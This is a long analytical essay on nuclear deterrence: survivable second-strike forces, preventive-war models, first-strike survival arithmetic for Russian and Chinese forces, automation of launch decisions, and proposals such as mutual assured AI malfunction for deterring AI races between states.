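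Baliga and Sjöström wrote about acquiring weapons, but their argument seems to extend to protecting them if "armed" is taken to mean "has a force that would survive". Better surveillance then acts like an inspection that the defender can't refuse. In the example, it would raise the share of small powers with a survivable force from 30 to 50 percent, and the chance of attack on those without one from 40 to 60 percent. The extension is limited because no real sensor is as reliable as the model's inspectors. Baliga and Sjöström also note that real programmes take several steps, and that a state partway through may be especially tempting to attack.

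### Showing a force without losing it

Baliga and Sjöström call military capability hard information because inspectors can check it, unlike a leader's type, which they call soft information. The difference matters for a defender that wants its threat believed. In an earlier example, the attacker thought there was a 5 percent chance that the victim's leaders would fire and a 90 percent chance that enough missiles would survive, so s was 4.5 percent. Proving that the missiles would survive raises s only to 5 percent, while proving that the leaders would fire raises it to 90 percent. If the attacker is instead sure that the leaders would fire but thinks it can find the missiles, proving that the missiles would survive raises s more.

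The signals don't transfer well either. Tying hands may show that a leader wants to retaliate, but the leader still can't fire missiles that the first strike destroyed. Slantchev also points out that whether a leader is willing to act is separate from whether the opponent believes it. By his account, Hitler was bluffing when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and France believed him. In 1939 Britain and France were not bluffing, but they still ended up in a war.

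A state can convey hard information simply by showing its weapons, but some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that retaliates automatically but keeps it secret, so it deters nobody. That machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, as would a tank or an ordinary missile. But a technique for jamming an enemy's missiles may be useless once the enemy understands which weakness it exploits. If a state claims to have such a technique without giving details, its enemy will probably not believe it, and if it demonstrates the technique, the enemy can develop countermeasures.

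The same trade-off applies to a hidden retaliatory force. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the force exists, and a 90 percent chance that it would survive if it did. Then s is 9 percent. Displaying the force removes the attacker's doubt that it exists, but may also reveal enough for the attacker to find it. The display therefore strengthens deterrence only if the force's chance of survival afterwards is above 9 percent. If that chance falls to 30 percent, s rises to 30 percent, which is enough to deter even the frightened attacker in the earlier example. If it falls to 5 percent, the display weakens deterrence.

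Ideally, an attacker knows that a retaliatory force exists but not where it is. A country can let others photograph a submarine in port and then hide it at sea. Mobile missiles are harder to advertise safely, because showing one may also reveal what kind of truck, garage or radio signal to look for.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For example, inspectors who count missiles to verify a limit may also learn where the missiles are, which would make them easier to target.

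States sometimes reveal part of a secret capability and hide the rest. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding it false details about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Green and Long conclude in a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when the enemy might struggle to respond. A defender with one small hidden force can seldom count on either condition.

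The attacker may have secrets too, as when the United States hid its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The bluffing game assumes that the defender knows whether it is strong, but a defender whose submarines are secretly being followed may sincerely claim to be strong and be wrong. Displaying its force can't correct the mistake, because the attacker knows more about the force's chances than the defender does. The attacker can't easily use its advantage to win concessions, because announcing it would prompt the defender to build quieter submarines. So the defender may stand firm in a crisis because it believes its threat holds, even though the attacker knows that it doesn't.

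## Models of a growing technological lead

Most of the models so far hold each side's forces fixed. When one side's technology is improving faster, its rival also has to plan for later years, and an arrangement that suits both sides now may not suit the stronger side later.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

Rational states have a reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives reasons they might fight anyway. One is private information. Another is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one side would break the deal as soon as it became strong enough.

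In the model, a rising state decides each year how to divide something in dispute, and a declining state accepts the division or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p1 this year and with a higher probability p2 from next year. The declining state values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. It loses c by fighting, measured in years of owning the whole prize. It attacks this year if

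δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the prize is a territory worth 10 a year and δ is 0.9, so owning it forever is worth 100. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 30 percent chance from next year, and it loses 20 by fighting. War this year is worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to it. War next year would be worth only 10, so from then on the rising state can take nine-tenths of the territory and leave it 1 a year. The most the rising state can offer now is the whole territory for this year, which makes waiting worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. So the declining state attacks. (In the formula, 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.33, which is more than 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.)

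A permanent split of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favour would be better for both than war, but nobody could stop the rising state from taking 90 next year.

The outcome depends on how fast the change happens. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by 5 points a year for eight years, instead of 40 points at once, the rising state could concede enough each year to avoid war. In the first year, holding the whole territory and then having a 65 percent chance of winning is worth 10 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5 to the declining state, slightly more than war.

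Fearon says that the declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It doesn't expect an attack, and neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this logic alone produced the war, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk it. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive war and in pre-emptive attacks, where each side wants to strike before the other does.

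The model predicts that the rising state will not start a war, because its position improves with time. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that some weak but rising states, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War, fought anyway, so the model evidently leaves out some reasons for war.

One solution is for the rising state to give up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, a practice known as compensation. Limits on missile defence are a modern equivalent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such limits in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but either side could withdraw, and the United States did in 2002. Concessions by the weaker side can invite further demands. Fearon notes that in 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it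 expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A state with a few hidden missiles has a similar reason not to reveal their locations, even in exchange for a generous settlement.

### Preventive attack on a nuclear power

Suppose the rising state has nuclear weapons, and an attack by the declining state has a chance s of provoking retaliation that brings a loss of 1,000. War this year is then worth 50 − 1,000s to the declining state. If s is above 1 percent, war next year would have negative value, so the rising state could take the whole territory, and waiting would be worth only the 10 from this year. The declining state therefore attacks if s is below 4 percent. Nuclear weapons make the future peace worse for the declining state, but they make a preventive attack even worse unless retaliation is very unlikely.

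The state with better technology may be the declining one in this sense, if its rival is about to protect its forces. In the earlier example, a successful disarming strike is worth 10. If s is 2 percent this year and will be 50 percent from next year, a strike is worth −10.2 now and −495 next year. The stronger state will strike now if it expects living with a secure rival to be worse than −10.2, a condition that is fairly easy to meet. If s is already 10 percent, a strike is worth −91 and the temptation is much smaller. A weak state is therefore in most danger when its current force is still very vulnerable and its rival can see that a much better one is almost ready.

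If the technological leader is pulling further ahead, the weaker state is in decline. Since the leader's retaliation is nearly certain, the weaker state would attack only if it expected peace to be almost as bad as nuclear war. A regime whose leaders expect their enemies to overthrow and kill them might expect that, but most regimes would probably try to strengthen their own forces first.

### What the weaker side can do

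The lagging state's simplest response is to build more weapons. If better sensors cut each missile's chance of surviving from 10 to 1 percent, a state that wants an average of five survivors needs 500 missiles instead of 50. Decoys and other countermeasures may be cheaper. Building the extra missiles takes years, during which the leader can see that its opportunity to strike first is shrinking. Like the missiles in Ellsberg's European example, the extra weapons also make the leader quicker to attack out of fear.

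Launch on warning works much faster, but the state may fire in response to an attack that isn't happening. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026), the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. If such a false alarm comes every five years and officers fail to catch one in a hundred, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.2 percent a year, or about 4 percent over twenty years. If a machine replaces the officers and misses one in ten, the chance over twenty years is about a third.

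The state could also delegate launch authority to local commanders, to use if they lose contact with the capital. An attacker could then no longer disarm the state by destroying its central command post. But if each of ten commanders has a 0.5 percent chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent. Horowitz expects AI to speed up conventional war, which would add to the pressure for launch on warning and delegation because leaders may fear losing before they have time to decide carefully.

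The Soviet Perimeter system combined delegation with automation. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, if it detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff and checked for a response. If none came, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Requiring both an apparent attack and silence from Moscow should have made a mistaken launch less likely, but the two signs could both be wrong at once, for example if a fault in the communications network cut off Moscow and also produced a false report of an attack. Accounts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

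Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to accept AI systems that offer speed or endurance but may be unreliable. The made-up figures below illustrate why. All chances are per year.

| | Vulnerable force | Secure force |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disarming attack, without launch on warning | 1% | 0.05% |
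| Chance of a disarming attack, with launch on warning | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a mistaken launch, with launch on warning | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total chance of disaster, with launch on warning | 0.3% | 0.21% |

Launch on warning cuts the vulnerable state's total risk from 1 to 0.3 percent and quadruples the secure state's risk. If the machine that fails to recognize one false alarm in ten decides whether to launch, the risk of a mistaken launch rises to 2 percent a year, and launch on warning increases even the vulnerable state's total risk. Even when launch on warning lowers that total, it could be a bad choice for the vulnerable state if a mistaken launch would destroy its cities and a disarming strike would spare them.

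If Horowitz is right, a leader that gets better at finding its rival's missiles makes the rival more likely to automate, and both then face the risk of error. Horowitz himself says the evidence for his argument is still thin. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in nuclear command, and in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review they promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that they will not hand key nuclear decisions to AI. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, including Poseidon, a very long-range torpedo.

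Russia is an awkward example, though, since it has the largest arsenal in the world. Horowitz attributes its interest in automation to its conventional forces being weaker than those of the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocrats like automation because soldiers may disobey them. That second explanation fits Russia and North Korea just as well, so it's hard to tell from these cases whether the interest in automation comes from fear of a first strike or fear of disobedient soldiers.

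Automation also has benefits. Faster detection might give leaders more time to think, and militaries have a strong interest in controlling their own weapons. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest at first, when people trust a new system more than they should. Later they may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. He favours an agreement to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but points out that states worried about their second strike would be the least willing to sign.

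### A race with no second strike

Some writers expect advanced AI to shift power more, and faster, than any earlier technology. They worry about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly invent ways to find every submarine and mobile missile its rivals had, or to shoot down whatever they launched. The value of s for its rivals could then fall close to zero.

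This looks like Fearon's problem in an extreme form, as the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly expect preventive war to be more likely if states can't credibly promise not to use such AI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways the United States could make that promise more believable, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its AI systems behave. This resembles compensation, since the leader gives up some of what its lead would let it do. But if the leader could rewrite the specifications later, it would still have to convince its rivals that it wouldn't.

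*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; updated May 2026) models a race between two states that can each deploy a very powerful AI system. The first state to deploy takes the whole prize if the system works as intended, but otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and the system has an even chance of working as intended.

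| | Catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 | Catastrophe is a loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −460 | −4,960 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −500 | −5,000 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, deploying first is 40 better than coming second, because each state suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either state in this model. It does in a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect peace and a state that strikes brings retaliation on itself. Tan concludes that the AI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because a state that waits can't punish the winner afterwards and suffers from the winner's mistakes anyway.

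With these numbers, the states race once the prize is worth more than 20, though deploying only becomes better than nobody deploying when the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes it wider. (The paper subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order in its formula for the width, but the conclusion holds.)

The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. Let r be the chance that it does. Waiting is then worth −500r in the first column, which beats −460 if r is below 92 percent. In the second column, waiting is better if r is below 99.2 percent. So a worse catastrophe deters unless each state is almost sure that the other will go ahead. This seems to be the main difference between Tan's model and a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint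 can be stable if the harm from the catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. Which is more useful depends on what rivals believe about each other, which can't be determined from either model.

Tan also considers sharing the prize. In the first column, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 percent of it for the states to wait as long as a planner who cared about both of them would like. But the winner would have to hand over the loser's share after becoming dominant, and Fearon says a rising state can't make that kind of promise. Inspections help early in the race, when they can show that the rival is far from finished. Near the end they may do harm, because a state that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

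### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that wants to wait safely could instead make sure that its rival can't deploy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this idea, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think this is already roughly the situation between the leading AI powers, and that governments should work to make it more stable.

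The possible attacks form a ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this ladder clear to each other and to build datacentres far from cities. They also want states to allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable.

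Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from MAD because it works only if states can find each other's datacentres, whereas a second-strike force deters because the enemy can't find it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that security around the projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states see in and interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the structures differ, since MAD relies on retaliation after an attack and MAIM on stopping a project before it is finished. They therefore think critics are wrong to ask whether a sabotaged state could retaliate.

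Unreliable sabotage can be enough to make waiting worthwhile. In the first column of Tan's example, waiting is better if the rival has less than a 92 percent chance of deploying, so sabotage that works one time in ten is enough. But if the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, deploying first is worth −10, and waiting is better only if sabotage works more than 98 percent of the time. The proposal is therefore weakest against a state that thinks winning would be worth nearly any risk, and it describes the stakes as about that high.

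One criticism of the proposal is that nobody knows where the red line is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, and expect states to advance in steps too small to justify a response. The proposal's proponents suggest drawing the line at AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, replies that this is the last possible point at which to react, and that the final stage might move too quickly to stop.

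Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the last stage taking months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. They say American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested exactly what would provoke it. This is a reasonable point about attacks that everyone would recognise, but it helps less with a line that a state could cross by slowly improving its ordinary research tools, especially if its own engineers couldn't say on which day they had crossed it.

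Projects may also be hidden. Wildeford and Delaney expect that underground sites or training spread across many locations could conceal one, and even if rivals can see a datacentre, they may not be able to tell how capable its AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need datacentres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have poor security. They add that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but their proposal depends on visibility more than most alternatives do. MIRI also argues that the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a specific threat.

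The strongest objection seems to be that sabotage only delays a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to the last good one. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the table-top exercises that MIRI's analysis draws on, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state that gives up its project in response to a threat loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it may as well continue.

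Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this. They say the policy can be useful even against a rival determined to race, because it would force the rival to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. A rival that pressed on regardless would also reveal its intentions. This is a good case for being able to slow a rival down, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that states would not dare to make the attempt.

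The threat of sabotage may also lack credibility, because the target state could deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A leader could go further and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, which would protect the datacentres that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that such threats could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

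*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, splits the argument into three steps and estimates a probability for each. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then take action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one person's judgement, and the steps are not really independent, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

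Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every warhead, because states can isolate their launch systems from outside networks, and a few dozen surviving weapons might be enough to deter. If that is right, a rival with a secure second strike has much less to fear from losing the AI race, and less reason to sabotage the leader's AI program. But a rival that doubts its second strike has more reason to act early, and might do so during a crisis over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

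## Calculations of how many weapons survive a first strike

Analysts use nuclear exchange models to estimate s, the chance that retaliation arrives, for real forces. The analysts count the targets an attacker would have to hit, assign warheads to them and calculate what would be left. Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 major models for the United States and the Soviet Union alone.

### The survival formula

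Let N be the number of targets, n the number of warheads aimed at each, and k the kill chance, meaning the chance that one warhead destroys its target. A target survives one warhead with probability 1 − k and all n of them with probability (1 − k)^n, so

expected survivors = N(1 − k)^n

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 300 missile silos, and each warhead independently has a 0.75 probability of destroying its silo, about 300 × 0.25² = 19 silos should survive.

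The kill chance depends on how often missiles fail and how close the warheads land to their targets. According to Scientific American (1983), American Minuteman missile silos could generally withstand blast pressures up to 2,000 pounds per square inch. This hardness and the warhead's explosive yield determine the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. If half of all warheads land within a distance c of their target, the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo is 1 − 0.5^x, where x is the square of (lethal radius / c). When the two distances are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Halving c raises it to 94 percent, while achieving the same increase with a bigger explosion takes about eight times the yield. If one missile in five also fails, the kill chance k is 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75.

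Better guidance greatly reduces the number of silos that survive a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that the best current one has about an 80 percent chance. With two warheads aimed at each of 300 silos, the expected number of surviving silos falls from 248 to 12.

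But an attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know the chance that nothing survives, which is [1 − (1 − k)^n]^N if the silos' fates are independent. With 300 silos and a k of 0.75, the results are as follows.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 19 | about 4 in a billion |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 1% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 31% |
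| 5 | 1,500 | 0.3 | 75% |

To have an even chance of destroying every silo, an attacker has to cut each silo's chance of survival to about 0.2 percent. In Ellsberg's model, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter a calm attacker. To get the risk below that, the attacker would need eight warheads per silo, or 2,400 in all, which is more than the United States has deployed.

### Errors that affect every warhead

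The formula assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a flaw in a guidance system or a wrong estimate of the silos' hardness would affect every warhead, and debris from one explosion may destroy the next warhead to arrive.

Suppose the attacker doesn't know whether k is 0.9 or 0.6 and thinks each equally likely. The average k is still 0.75, but two warheads per silo now leave, on average, either 3 survivors or 48. The chance that none survives rises from 4 in a billion to about 2.5 percent, because k might turn out to be high. With five warheads per silo the chance falls from 75 to 52 percent, and with eight it falls from over 99 to about 91 percent. Firing more warheads can make up for independent failures, but it helps much less with an error that all the warheads share.

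Shared errors also matter on the defender's side, as in the earlier example of 100 missiles that all wait for orders from one command post. If there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker has broken the code that reveals every missile's position, an average of ten of the 100 missiles survive, but s is only 10 percent.

### The United States and Russia in 2006

In the best-known recent calculation, *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably disarm either Russia or China with a first strike. They modelled a surprise attack on Russia, the harder case, in which 2,890 American warheads struck 799 targets and destroyed all of Russia's long-range weapons.

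The result depends on the state of Russia's forces when the attack comes. In the model, its submarines are in port, its bombers are at a few bases, its mobile missiles are in their garrisons, and Russia can't launch anything before the first warheads land. Lieber and Press thought an attack on Russian forces that were on alert would probably fail.

In *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, published on his website, Pavel Podvig (2006), an expert on Russian nuclear forces, questioned several of Lieber and Press's assumptions, and they answered in the comments. They had written that Russia's mobile missiles rarely patrolled, but Podvig replied that little was known about patrol rates. He said some evidence suggested that up to 25 percent of the missiles were supposed to be in the field in peacetime, and he thought it a stretch to assume that none were. Lieber and Press said that experts had told them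 there were times when none were, and that Russia had earlier strained to disperse even a single regiment of nine missiles.

The result depends on this disagreement over a few vehicles. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each missile in the field, it would destroy all nine missiles of a dispersed regiment only 39 percent of the time. Podvig expected Russia to have perhaps 75 mobile missiles by 2010. If a quarter of them were dispersed, the chance of destroying every dispersed missile would be about 14 percent.

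They also disagreed about how much warning Russia would get. Russia's radar network had a gap in the east, and Lieber and Press thought that missiles from submarines in the Pacific could arrive through it with almost no warning. Podvig answered that the gap was smaller than it looked and that missiles flying through it couldn't reach all the targets. Lieber and Press suggested using stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles against western Russia. They added that Russian leaders distrusted their own warning system and probably wouldn't act on it. That may be right, but an attacker would have to be very sure of it. If a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying everything that stays on the ground, and the victim has a 10 percent chance of launching in time, then s, the chance that the victim can retaliate, is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15 percent.

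*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) contains letters of reply from three political scientists. One of them, James Wirtz, objected that the assumptions guaranteed an American victory. He argued that, given the same advantages, Russia would have had primacy and only the American submarines at sea would have survived. He added that leaders would be tempted to attack only in a crisis, when both sides would probably have alerted their forces, and would have no reason to attack in calm times, when a strike might work. Even a successful attack, he argued, would use up nearly the whole American strategic arsenal and might leave the United States weaker than Britain, France or China until it had rebuilt.

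Lieber and Press agreed that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely. They worried that a state with a vulnerable peacetime force would have to disperse its missiles in a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack and tempt the other side to strike first. In Ellsberg's terms, alerting the force raises s, which makes the stronger state safer to provoke, but also raises q, the stronger state's fear of being attacked. Wirtz's argument is strong against the idea that the United States could have used its primacy at will, but this danger remains because dispersal takes time.

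Since 2006, Russia has put a larger share of its warheads on mobile missiles and has been building quieter submarines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, applies the same arithmetic to the United States. It uses published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness to argue that American silo-based missiles would survive a first strike, so a president has no need to launch them within 20 minutes of a warning.

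In 2017, Lieber and Press extended their claim from one moment to a trend, arguing that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, just as better accuracy had made hardened targets easier to destroy. In a letter published by the American Physical Society, critics replied that Lieber and Press had not compared improvements in finding weapons with improvements in hiding them, so they hadn't shown that the seekers would gain the edge. This is a fair criticism of the claim about sensors, but the claim about accuracy is easier to defend because silos can't move.

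### China's smaller force

China kept a very small nuclear force for decades, so its chance of retaliating depended on a few missiles. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all three cases, and concluded that its standard for effective deterrence is very low. He calls China's approach "first strike uncertainty", which means preventing an opponent from being confident of complete success.

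Wu doesn't think that just any uncertainty about retaliation is enough to deter an attack. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he points to the nuclear threats that the Soviet Union made against China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. By his account, the superpowers began to believe in Chinese retaliation only in the mid-1970s, and Chinese leaders were not confident of it until the mid-1980s. The Belfer Center's seminar summary *Merits of Uncertainty* adds that China put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. Nobody attacked China in these decades, which fits Wu's view that a small chance of retaliation deters, but it would also fit the view that nobody wanted to attack China enough to need deterring.

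Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States could escape mutual vulnerability with China, and whether it should try. China then had about 20 missiles in silos and 25 mobile missiles that could reach American cities. They estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that no silo missile would survive an American first strike if the United States had located all the silos. This implies that each silo had a 0.3 to 3 percent chance of surviving. If the United States could see which of its missiles had failed and quickly launch replacements, the chance of destroying every silo would be at least 90 percent.

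They thought that the mobile missiles would probably survive. The rest of the calculation runs as follows:

- 25 mobile missiles survive, and 80 percent of them launch successfully, leaving 20;
- the United States fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has a 30 percent chance of hitting, so a warhead gets through 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time;
- about 10 warheads arrive, or nearly all 20 if China uses decoys and attacks the American radars.

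This calculation assumes that China puts its forces on alert early in a crisis, can launch from unprepared sites, hides its missiles competently, and can still give the order after an attack on its command system. Glaser and Fetter say that American prospects would be much better if any of these assumptions failed. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 66 percent. If satellites and other sensors could find the launchers, which is an engineering question, 25 weapons might destroy them while they were parked, or 100 to 300 while they were moving along roads.

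Researchers at RAND, whose work Glaser and Fetter cite, estimate that the number of Chinese warheads that would survive an American first strike depends heavily on alert levels.

| | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Low alert | 6 | 15–27 |
| High alert | 15 | 41–72 |

Going on high alert more than doubled the number of surviving weapons in both 2003 and 2017. Fourteen years of modernisation raised the number surviving at low alert to what it would have been at high alert in 2003.

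In a set of letters, Green, Long and colleagues (2017) accused Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move", because their analysis stopped after China had countered American sensors and before the United States could respond. Green and Long also stressed that a mobile missile must survive for as long as the crisis or war lasts, and that its crew needs fuel, rest and contact with headquarters. If the United States had a 2 percent chance of destroying each missile on any given day, only about 14 of the 25 would be left after a month. About 11 would launch successfully, and the 44 interceptors that Glaser and Fetter counted would allow four for each. If China used no decoys, fewer than three warheads would then get through.

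Green and Long doubted that China would solve its command problem either. The Soviet Union required three members of the high command to authorise a launch because its leaders feared losing control of the weapons, and Green and Long expected other authoritarian governments to share that fear. Glaser and Fetter accepted that countermeasures can themselves be countered, but replied that China would be richer and more capable than the Soviet Union had been, and that it was wishful thinking to count on China failing to protect its deterrent.

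Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American capabilities might push China to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning. China's behaviour since then has mostly supported them, and it has built some 300 new silos. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and the Pentagon has projected at least 1,500 by 2035.

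In the table for 300 silos, a disarming strike with five warheads per silo would use 1,500 of the roughly 1,770 warheads that the United States has deployed, leaving few for Russia, and would still have a one-in-four chance of leaving at least one silo intact. China could get this benefit without filling every silo. If it spread 100 missiles among 300 silos and the attacker couldn't tell which were full, the attacker would have to target all of them. Two warheads per silo would use 600 warheads, or six for each missile, and leave about six missiles. The end of New START helps the attacker somewhat, because the United States may now deploy some of the 1,900 or so warheads that it holds in reserve. Silos are also fixed targets, so a future attacker with more and better warheads could change these numbers. China would still have its mobile missiles and submarines.

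### How many surviving warheads are enough

Estimates of how much retaliation it takes to deter differ widely. McNamara's early standard was the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which by American calculations took about 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter point out that this figure was based mainly on the fact that further warheads would have added little damage, rather than on evidence about what Soviet leaders would tolerate. The calculations also left out damage from fire. When later estimates included it, the number of such warheads needed to kill a fifth of the population was about 70 for the Soviet Union and 40 for the United States.

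Tom Sauer, another of the three letter writers, thought that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter, because he could hardly imagine an American interest worth the certain loss of a major city. Podvig noted that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union required its forces to be able to deliver 200 warheads in retaliation, but he thought that by 2006 "just a chance to deliver something" was enough. Bundy called the loss of one city a catastrophic blunder and ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history".

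Glaser and Fetter agree that the threat of a small retaliation is enough to deter, but they treat damage limitation, the second of McNamara's aims, separately and set a range of damage for judging it. The lower end is ten warheads on ten cities, which might do harm far beyond the immediate destruction by wrecking the systems that an economy depends on. The upper end is the equivalent of 40 one-megaton warheads. In 2016, they judged that the United States could keep the damage below the upper end but not the lower one. They expected it to come close to losing even that ability once China had about 100 mobile missiles, which they calculated could deliver the equivalent of 36 one-megaton warheads.

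Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, wrote that if a first strike and missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think this is probably wrong, because it's hard to name anything an American leader would do if it meant losing 10 to 40 million lives but not if it meant losing 120 million. Ellsberg's model supports them when the leader sees little risk of being attacked. But if L is 120 million deaths, D is 10 to 40 million and retaliation is certain, the critical risk (the perceived chance of enemy attack above which striking first looks better) falls from nearly 100 percent to between 8 and 33 percent. Such a capability may therefore make a leader much more likely to start a war out of fear, without making them much more likely to start one out of ambition.

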